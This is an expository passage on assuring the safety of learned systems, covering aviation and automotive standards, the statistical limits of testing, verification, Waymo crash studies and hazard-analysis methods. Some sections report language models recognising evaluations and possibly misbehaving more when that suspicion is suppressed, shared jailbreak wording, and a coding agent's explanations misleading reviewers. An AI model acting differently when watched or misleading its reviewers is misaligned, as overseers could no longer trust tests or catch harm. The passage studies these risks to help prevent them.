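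Each step of the method fails for a neural network. A pedestrian detector has no written requirement for each image, so there is nothing to link the code to. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that even the check for untested code stops working. Every input passes through the whole network, so one test image can give 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

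General functional safety standards have the same gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main standard of this kind, strongly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its highest level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers will need other kinds of safety argument.

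### Standards for learned components in 2026

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been developing a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and supporting documents due in mid-2027.

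The draft replaces the link between requirements and code with "learning assurance". The developer states requirements for both the data and the component, and shows that the data cover the operating domain and are correctly labelled. The developer then tests the trained network on separate data, freezes it, and checks that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the machines used to train it.

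All this can expose many mistakes, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion. The committee seems to accept this, because the first edition will cover only levels C and D, where a failure would not normally kill anyone. It has not agreed on what to require at levels A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator won't accept learned components at those levels for now either.

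The regulators have taken different approaches. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, prefers to settle the general rules first. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third edition of its guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a further proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

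The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, on how to show that a small neural network complies with existing rules. The network counts as level D because it only suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a network and doesn't cover measurement of the finished product well enough. The 1993 papers support this worry, since a record of following a good process is modest evidence about the next product. But they also show that measurement alone can't establish that failures are rare enough for the highest levels.

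Carmakers rely on more than one standard. Nolte and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but don't perform well enough, such as a detector that misses someone in fog. In December 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification for AI in road vehicles, which gives guidance on data, training and safety arguments. None of these sets a crash rate that a driverless car must meet. In Europe a manufacturer must convince an authority before it sells an automated car, whereas in the United States it certifies its own vehicles.

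### What weakens test results for learned systems

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. If a detector finds all 3,000 people in a test, the rule gives a ceiling of one miss in 1,000. But if only 60 of those people were walking in the dark, the ceiling for darkness is one miss in 20. A taxi company that runs cars with this detector mostly at night can't rely on the one-in-1,000 figure.

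The National Academies describe several ways that conditions in use can differ from those in training. Developers may have missed part of the operating domain or simulated scenes that are too dangerous to stage. A medical system trained at a university hospital can do worse at a veterans' hospital because the patients differ. Learning also favours common cases, so errors increase if rare cases become common. One system learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears, and would have passed any test in which bears always stood in snow.

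A developer can program a car to stop when it leaves its operating domain, but the car may need another learned component to recognise fog or darkness, and this component also makes mistakes. New things will also appear inside the domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected the data.

Deliberate attacks break the assumption of fair sampling. A failure that affects one image in a billion hardly matters if images arrive at random, but an attacker can search for that image and use it every time. Researchers measure resistance to such attacks by making tiny changes to pictures and counting how often a classifier still labels them correctly. The National Academies report that the best systems on one well-known benchmark stay correct on little more than 70% of pictures. Language models have the same weakness. If a model refuses 10,000 harmful requests in a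 row, the ceiling on its failure rate for similar requests is three in 10,000, but somebody who finds wording that gets past its refusals can share it with thousands of people.

Identical copies of an AI system can also fail together. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software and misjudged the truck's movement in the same way. Two human drivers would not necessarily have made the same mistake. Waymo recalled the software in all 444 of its cars.

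Each software update raises the question that Littlewood and Strigini asked about fixes, which is whether evidence from the old version still applies to the new one. A developer whose self-driving cars have covered a hundred million miles may have driven only a small part of them with the current version. The older miles are still useful if the new version is similar, but there is no accepted measure of how similar two trained networks are. The same problem arises with language models, because developers replace whole models every few months.

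A language model can also recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to rate how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have given the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

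A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In one set of automated tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved moderately more often in some tests. Suppressing activity inside a model can have other effects, so the experiment doesn't show how the model behaves with real users, but it does give testers reason not to assume that the model behaves the same way with them as it does in tests.

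Carmakers have produced the same problem on purpose. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to clean their exhaust properly only when they detected an emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More or longer tests in the same laboratory would not have exposed this. Researchers found it by measuring emissions on the road.

Many AI safety tests have simpler statistical faults. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on a pass rate, typically without a confidence interval, and that 81% look only for risks that researchers had defined in advance. If a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test, its score is perfect, but by the rule of three its true rate of compliance with such requests could still be as high as 1.5%, at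 95% confidence.

A pass rate also leaves out how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also over 100 times as common in real conversations. The proposed formula implies that the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its formula.) The formula improves on the raw score but does not account for severity, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex.

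### Proofs in place of tests

A mathematical proof could avoid the need for billions of trials, because it covers every input within a stated range. Such a proof is possible because a neural network is made of simple parts. In a common design, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A program called a verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates the range of totals each neuron could receive. If a neuron's total is always positive or always negative, the verifier has only one case to consider, but if it could be either, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases.

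If n neurons could each be either on or off, there can be 2^n combinations, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked networks designed for an aircraft collision warning system, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved that most of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead, approaching, and within a certain range of distances.

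A camera image has far more than five inputs, and the networks that process it are far larger. The National Academies say in their review that the best verifiers have been tested on small sets of small images and fall orders of magnitude short of the scale of networks used for perception. The computation required can grow exponentially even for medium-sized networks. The National Academies do not consider it feasible to scale up existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

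Another obstacle, besides size, is stating what to prove. The collision warning proof was possible because engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" that way. Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, for example that a network which recognises a person in one picture will still do so if every pixel changes slightly. Such a proof helps against some attacks, but it doesn't cover the changes caused by rain or a new kind of pushchair. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993, writing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the real world.

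*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of machines such as cars and robots prove that a machine's residual risk is below a threshold, rather than that it is safe in every situation. The residual risk is the share of scenarios in which the machine fails, weighted by how often each scenario occurs. After proving that the risk is below one threshold, the developer improves the machine and then proves that it meets a lower one. The paper's example thresholds range from one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles goods to one per billion flight hours for an aircraft.

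This fits the engineers' definition of safety well, because it allows some failures and states how many. The weights are hard to find, though. A developer that samples scenarios at random needs about 3/θ of them without a failure, which is the original problem. It needs far fewer if it tests dangerous scenarios more often than they happen. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000. If a driverless car gets through 3,000 test cut-ins without a crash, the ceiling on its crash rate is one per 1,000 cut-ins, or one cut-in crash per 100 million trips. Showing the same with ordinary trips would take 300 million of them.

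The saving is real, but it depends on two other numbers being right. If sharp cut-ins are ten times as common as the developer thought, the risk is ten times as high. The figure also covers only cut-ins, so the developer needs a similar result for every other dangerous scenario, including any that nobody has listed. He and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can badly underestimate risk because they differ from the real world. Their paper sets out a research programme, and nobody has yet carried out such a proof for a car in ordinary traffic.

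### Driverless cars on the road

Driverless cars are the best measured of the learned systems that could kill people, because companies must report crashes and know exactly how far their cars have driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would need to drive to show that their failures are rare enough. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

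| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No more injuries per mile than human drivers, if the cars injure nobody | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers, if the cars kill nobody | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first two rows use the rule of three. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. The last row is much larger because a developer would have to record many deaths, rather than none, to tell a rate of 0.87 from one of 1.09. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could show that these cars are safe by test driving them before they go on sale.

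Waymo has since driven far enough to answer part of the question. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 0.6 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities, a reduction of 80%. For police-reported crashes, the reduction was 55%.

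A larger study by many of the same researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took data on Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They took data on human drivers' crashes from police records and matched it to the kinds of vehicles, roads and places Waymo used. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent for Waymo (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%).

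These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But critics have reasonable questions about the comparison. The researchers work for Waymo. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many injuries were missing from the human figures. A high estimate makes Waymo look better. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so part of the benefit could come from better brakes.

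Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Claims depend on who was liable, not on whether someone called the police. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent cars. Waymo took part in this study too, but Swiss Re supplied the human data.

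In Europe, the legal standard for a driverless car is a careful driver, but all these studies use the average driver. Waymo's researchers came closer to this stricter standard by simulating 16 roles in real fatal crashes, each time replacing a driver who had not caused the crash with their software. The software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and a model of a sober human who always watched the road avoided 10. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is some evidence that the software is as good as an attentive driver in such crashes, but it comes from Waymo's own simulation.

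The evidence on deaths is far weaker. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and at least two people had died in crashes involving them. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been about 1.5 deaths over that distance. A count of two is consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so Waymo could be six times as safe as the average or almost five times as dangerous. The average is also an imperfect comparison because it includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo had rarely carried passengers.

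Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either death. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. But even if we assume the software caused no deaths, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 2.4 such deaths per 100 million miles, twice the average for all road deaths. We can reasonably expect fewer deaths from cars that have far fewer serious crashes, but this is an inference from injuries, and BP's experience at Texas City is a reason to check it. The link between injuries and deaths should be closer on the road, because the same kinds of collision cause both.

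Waymo's cars have had specific faults despite good overall safety figures. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Later that year its cars repeatedly broke the law by driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases by November, at least five of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

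Nobody was hurt in the school bus cases, so they did not affect the injury rate. An analyst who looked only at injuries per mile would have missed a fault that put children in particular at risk. NHTSA began its investigation after a media report and a video of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Footage from the Austin school district's bus cameras then showed Waymo cars repeatedly passing stopped buses.

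### Models with very large numbers of users

General-purpose models build up a record of use much faster than cars do. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100 million conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations before release has a 0.01% chance of seeing it. At a billion conversations a day, the harm happens about ten times a day. In principle, the developer could measure its rate better from a week of use than from any test it could feasibly run.

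In practice, somebody has to notice the harm. A crash leaves a damaged car and a report, but bad medical advice may hurt a person days after the conversation ends, and the developer may never hear of it. Developers use other AI systems to search conversations for warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. A developer can quickly measure something this common, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of these people the model helped and how many it harmed.

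This kind of measurement also uses the public as test subjects. A developer can limit the damage by giving a new model to a few users first. With 1% of the traffic, the harm in the example would happen about once in ten days instead of ten times a day. The first case would take longer to appear, after the same number of conversations on average, but fewer people would be harmed while the developer fixed the problem. If the fix took a week, probably one more person or none would be harmed at 1%, compared with about 70 at full scale.

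This works only if the first failure is small enough to survive and learn from. If a model gives one person the missing step for a biological weapon, the first failure may kill more people than all the common harms combined. A billion harmless conversations beforehand would have been weak evidence that it couldn't happen.

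## Designing AI systems to limit harm

When testing can't show that failures are rare enough, engineers can still limit the harm a failure does. They assume that some parts will fail, work out how this could hurt someone, and change the design. Older methods start from a broken part, but a newer one starts from an unsafe action, so engineers can also use it to identify accidents that could happen without anything breaking.

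### Starting from a broken part

Suppose a hospital gives its pharmacists an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads a patient's record and proposes a drug dose. A pharmacist approves or changes the dose and enters the order, and a nurse gives the drug.

A fault tree begins with an unwanted outcome, here an overdose, and works backwards through its causes. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), and Boeing later developed it for aerospace. The analyst joins the causes with logic gates, using an AND gate when all the causes must occur together and an OR gate when any one of them is enough.

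In the simplest fault tree for the hospital, an overdose requires that the assistant propose too high a dose AND that the pharmacist approve it. The assistant proposes too high a dose if the record gives the wrong weight OR the model makes a mistake. If wrong weights cause 2 excessive proposals in every 10,000 cases and model mistakes cause 8, the assistant proposes too high a dose in 1 case in 1,000. If the pharmacist misses 1 excessive dose in 20, the patient gets an overdose in 1 case in 20,000.

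The last step needs the rate at which the pharmacist misses this assistant's mistakes, which may differ from the rate for other mistakes. If the assistant explains its wrong doses so persuasively that the pharmacist misses half of them, the figure rises to 1 in 2,000.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards instead. The analyst lists every part or step, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. An assistant's confusion of milligrams with micrograms might score 10, 2 and 4, and its use of an out-of-date brand name might score 2, 8 and 5. Both products are 80, although a thousandfold overdose can kill and an old brand name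 is mostly a nuisance.

Khlaaf considers both methods unsuitable for AI systems because they come from hardware safety and rely on measured rates of random failure, which models, like other software, don't have. The design also determines how a model learns, but not what. She would use FMEA only for individual components, within an assessment of the whole system.

### Starting from an unsafe action

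Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component met its specification. The method describes a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or software. Each controller acts on something, gets feedback from it, and relies on a "process model", its picture of what is going on. Accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out four steps that the hospital could follow for its assistant.

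The analyst first lists the losses the hospital wants to avoid, which are a patient's death or injury, lost time for pharmacists, and a leak of private records. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses and that the hospital has some control over. For the patient, these are orders with too high or too low a dose and orders that come too late. The hospital can't control whether a patient has poor kidney function, so the hazard is a dose that doesn't allow for it.

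The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Managers set the rules for pharmacists and choose the version of the model. The pharmacist controls the order, and blood tests provide feedback on the patient. The assistant officially only advises, but if managers make pharmacists justify every change to a proposal, the assistant controls the pharmacist in practice. Rismani and colleagues noticed this with a Dutch system for predicting sepsis in premature babies, which effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires physicians to use it.

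In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | The assistant proposes a dose | The pharmacist approves a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something takes it when it is unsafe | It proposes an adult dose for a child | The pharmacist approves twice what the patient needs |
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | It skips a patient whose record is incomplete | The pharmacist rejects the right dose of an urgent antibiotic |
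| It comes too early or too late | It proposes a dose before the latest kidney result arrives | The pharmacist approves the dose hours after the patient needed it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | It repeats yesterday's proposal after the patient's kidneys get worse | A seven-day approval stays in force after the kidneys get worse |

The last step is to look for causes. The pharmacist might approve a double dose because the model proposed one, or because the pharmacist misread a correct proposal. Suppose the patient needs 5 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, and the model writes "10 mg daily in two doses". The pharmacist reads this as 10 mg twice a day and orders that. The patient gets double the right dose, even though the order software recorded what the pharmacist typed and a test of the model's accuracy would mark its answer as correct.

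In the sepsis study, Rismani and colleagues similarly found that a physician who doesn't understand the reason for an alarm could order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis, even when the alarm is correct. They think this kind of misunderstanding is a more common cause of harm with AI because people without special training use it, whereas trained specialists operate most safety-critical software. They also found that a system's abilities can change through updates, retraining or wider use, and its safeguards may not keep up. Conventional STPA rarely considers this cause.

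Each cause leads to a constraint, a rule that the new design must enforce.

| Why the pharmacist approves the wrong dose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist misreads a correct proposal | The screen shows the amount per dose, the doses per day and the daily total separately, and copies them into the order |
| A kidney result arrives after the proposal | The order software withdraws the proposal until the assistant has used the new result |
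| After hundreds of good proposals, the pharmacist stops checking | The hospital adds test proposals with known mistakes, which can't reach the ward, and counts how many the pharmacists catch |
| An update changes how the model words its proposals | The hospital doesn't install a new version until pharmacists have tried it |

The analyst then repeats the steps for the new design, because safeguards are controllers too and can cause harm themselves. For example, withdrawing a proposal could delay an urgent dose. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software that uses machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

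An experienced analyst could have added "pharmacist misreads a correct proposal" to the fault tree, but nothing in that method prompts the analyst to think of it, whereas in STPA the analyst examines every action a controller takes and how the controller understands the situation. However, STPA produces no probabilities. The hospital could use it to identify how patients might come to harm and what to change, but to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, the hospital would still need to measure how often pharmacists approve a wrong dose.

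### What these methods have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image program. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such systems, then analysed three stages of the product's life. FMEA produced 22 failure modes for preparing the training data, 14 for combining the model with its filters and 11 for an artist's use of the program. STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions for the same stages. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

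Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words that particular social groups use, making the program work less well for artists from those groups. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The similar totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because one researcher led all six analyses and nobody knows how many problems there were to find.

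In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent that works inside a typical frontier AI company. They examined the risk that staff might no longer be able to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected fault trees because control could be lost gradually, with no single event to trace back from. They also rejected numerical risk estimates, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

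One unsafe action that Carlucci and colleagues found with STPA is that staff shut down the agent too late. This could happen even if everyone does their job, because the warning can wait in a queue or the company's procedure can take too long. They also compared the safety policies that AI companies publish. The policies named someone who could widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it again.

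They used a third method, functional resonance analysis, to look for accidents that arise from ordinary variation in people's work. The analysis suggested that an agent's explanation of its code could mislead the person reviewing it. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check that the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging the code independently. This could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The hospital's pharmacist has the same problem if the assistant gives reasons for each dose.

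Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and did not confirm that any of these problems occur in a real company. They used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios and say that other analysts would probably produce a different list. They dropped two of their own ideas, one because the company's existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. They did not rank the remaining problems because the public record has no data on how often they occur.

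Language models can speed up this kind of analysis, but a tool that uses them has hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, for example, that the tool could email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that work without probabilities, taken from engineering, medicine and other fields. Gutfraind had helped to test the catalogue on a language model that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes made things up. The testers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. Another 31% had already been considered or used.

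These studies suggest that the methods give engineers useful ideas, but none measured whether a product did less harm as a result. The methods also take time that AI companies may not want to spend. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people in the industry and concluded that STPA and FMEA could help structure their work but would be hard to fit into its fast pace.

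### Four design principles

Once engineers know the hazards, they have to choose how to reduce them. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorted 24 principles from the engineering literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) looked for a machine learning equivalent of each group.

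Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen doesn't need equipment to prevent hydrogen fires. For a learned system, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using models whose rules people can read, and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. When IBM wanted to predict which employees would resign, a readable model turned out to rely partly on contracts that required staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. This pattern would not last, and the developers might have missed it in a neural network.

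Models with readable rules can be less accurate, and nobody knows how to write such rules for recognising a pedestrian. Adding an explanation to a neural network afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the network uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) called inherently safe AI a distant prospect and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins. But engineers can remove hazards from the system around the model. If a hospital's AI assistant has no connection to the ward, it can't cause an overdose unless a person enters the order.

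Safety reserves, or margins, allow for conditions worse than the designer expects. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice its maximum planned load. For a learned system, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose comparing a model with the best one possible under each set of conditions, and choosing the model whose worst shortfall is smallest. In symbols, the developer picks the model h that minimises

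max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

where θ stands for the conditions, R(h, θ) is the model's expected loss under them and R*(θ) is the lowest loss that any model could achieve. Suppose a carmaker can choose between two pedestrian detectors, and 90% of driving is by day.

| | Misses by day | Misses at night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Detector B | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.60% |
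| Best possible | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |

Detector A has a slightly better average, so ordinary training would favour it. But at night it is 4 percentage points worse than the best possible detector, while B is never more than 0.5 points worse. B is the safer choice if the carmaker isn't sure how much its customers will drive at night.

This protects people only under the conditions the developer thought to include. If nobody included snow, the calculation does not account for it. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers also use safety factors to allow for unknown kinds of failure and for mistakes in their own calculations. A bridge with spare strength has some protection against all of these, but a learned system has no single quantity like strength that a developer could double.

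Safe failure means that the system stays safe when it stops working. A fuse cuts the current, and a dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person when its confidence is low. But its confidence is a poor guide when its training data contains few similar cases. IBM's data, for example, included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else like that. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending such cases to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

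Handing control to a person also takes time. A pharmacist can work out a dose without an AI assistant, but a driver can't take over a car within milliseconds. If nobody can take over, the system has to reach a safe state by stopping without causing harm, which may be difficult for a car on a busy motorway.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as training, audits and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include publishing the training data so that outsiders can check it for problems, and designing development tools that warn people about common mistakes. These measures are easy to add, but they depend on people doing what the designer expects.

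In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drives itself. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the case to illustrate Leveson's view that operators' mistakes are a product of their working environment.

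Leveson offers three principles for designing that environment. The operator should have more than one way to keep the system safe, be able to act in small steps, and be able to see and undo a mistake before it does harm. In the hospital, pharmacists could keep a dosing handbook that doesn't depend on the assistant and approve one day's treatment at a time. The order software could show them the final order and let them cancel it until the nurse collects the drug.

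### Limiting where a system works and what it can do

If engineers can't make a learned system safe everywhere, they can restrict where people use it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports that industrial standards suggest limiting the operating domain of critical machine-learning functions, because the technology isn't ready for more. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that the system had not been designed to recognise a crossing lorry. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either have designed the system to detect such a predictable hazard or allowed its use only where its errors could not be dangerous.

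Khlaaf extends operating domains from cars to AI in general. Her version covers the application, the people involved, the system's entry points, the groups it might treat unfairly, and assets such as data and money. The hospital could limit its assistant to 50 common drugs and to adult patients with a recent kidney test. Ordinary software can enforce these limits by reading fields in the patient's record. A domain that depends on meaning is much harder to enforce. If pharmacists can type any question, the hospital needs another fallible learned system to judge whether the question is about an approved use, just as a car may need one to recognise fog.

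For an agent, permissions matter at least as much as the operating domain. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete the records, even if it tries. Permissions can also limit the size of a loss. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts a design as inherently safer if it reduces a hazard until its consequences are tolerable. A £50 spending limit on a purchasing agent would be an example, provided the agent can't get round it by making many small purchases.

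Every restriction on an AI system also blocks some useful work, so people ask for exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that exceptions to a coding agent's permissions can build up over months. Each may be reasonable, but a reviewer who considers them one at a time may not notice how much the agent can do in total.

### When safeguards fail together

Engineers rarely rely on one safeguard. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround these with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson explains that not all of these barriers are necessary by the usual calculations. The extra ones are there in case a canister fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations.

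The Titanic is Hansson's example of the opposite. Its builders divided the hull into 16 compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. They thought it could not sink, and gave it lifeboats for only about half of the people on board. Hansson then imagines a ship so safe that its lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He argues that a good engineer would still fit them, because the calculation might be wrong.

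The possibility that a risk analysis is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a ship sinking at one in a million per voyage. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. An ALARP test that used the analyst's figure would understate the benefit of lifeboats by a factor of 11. But this is not a reason to fit every conceivable safeguard, since the same argument would apply to a second set of lifeboats and a third.

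Adding safeguards helps much less if they fail for the same reason, a problem engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose an AI company puts two filters in front of a model, and each misses 1 harmful request in 100. If the misses are independent, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose a tenth of each filter's misses are shared, perhaps because both filters learned mainly from English text and miss the same requests in other languages. Then, out of a million harmful requests, 1,000 get past both filters for the shared reason and another 81 by coincidence, which is about 1 in 900.

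| Number of filters | Harmful requests missed if independent | Missed if a tenth of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third filter with the same weakness hardly helps. If the company halved the miss rates of the two filters, about 1 in 1,900 requests would get through. If it left the miss rates alone but reduced the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth, about 1 in 5,000 would. In this example, reducing the overlap between the filters' misses helps more than halving their miss rates. These figures apply only to ordinary requests, not to those an attacker has chosen to get past the filters.

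Gutfraind and Bier therefore recommend using different kinds of filters. The hospital could combine a pharmacist's check with ordinary software that enforces a fixed maximum dose for each drug. The software applies the limit however well-written the explanation is, whereas a second language model that reads the same record and explanation might accept the explanation because it is well written.

Safeguards that start out different can also weaken together. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring. When staff are busy and nothing has gone wrong for a while, they may allow more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review code faster. All the safeguards then let more through at once. A new model can suddenly have a similar effect, because the staff set up the monitoring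 for the old one. Measuring each safeguard only once, before release, would miss both problems.

### The whole system, and models without a fixed use

Dobbe argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Safety is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and software, so the analysis has to cover all of them. For example, police might use a crime-prediction model whose developers have corrected for some bias in its outputs. If officers already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests will become training data for the next model.

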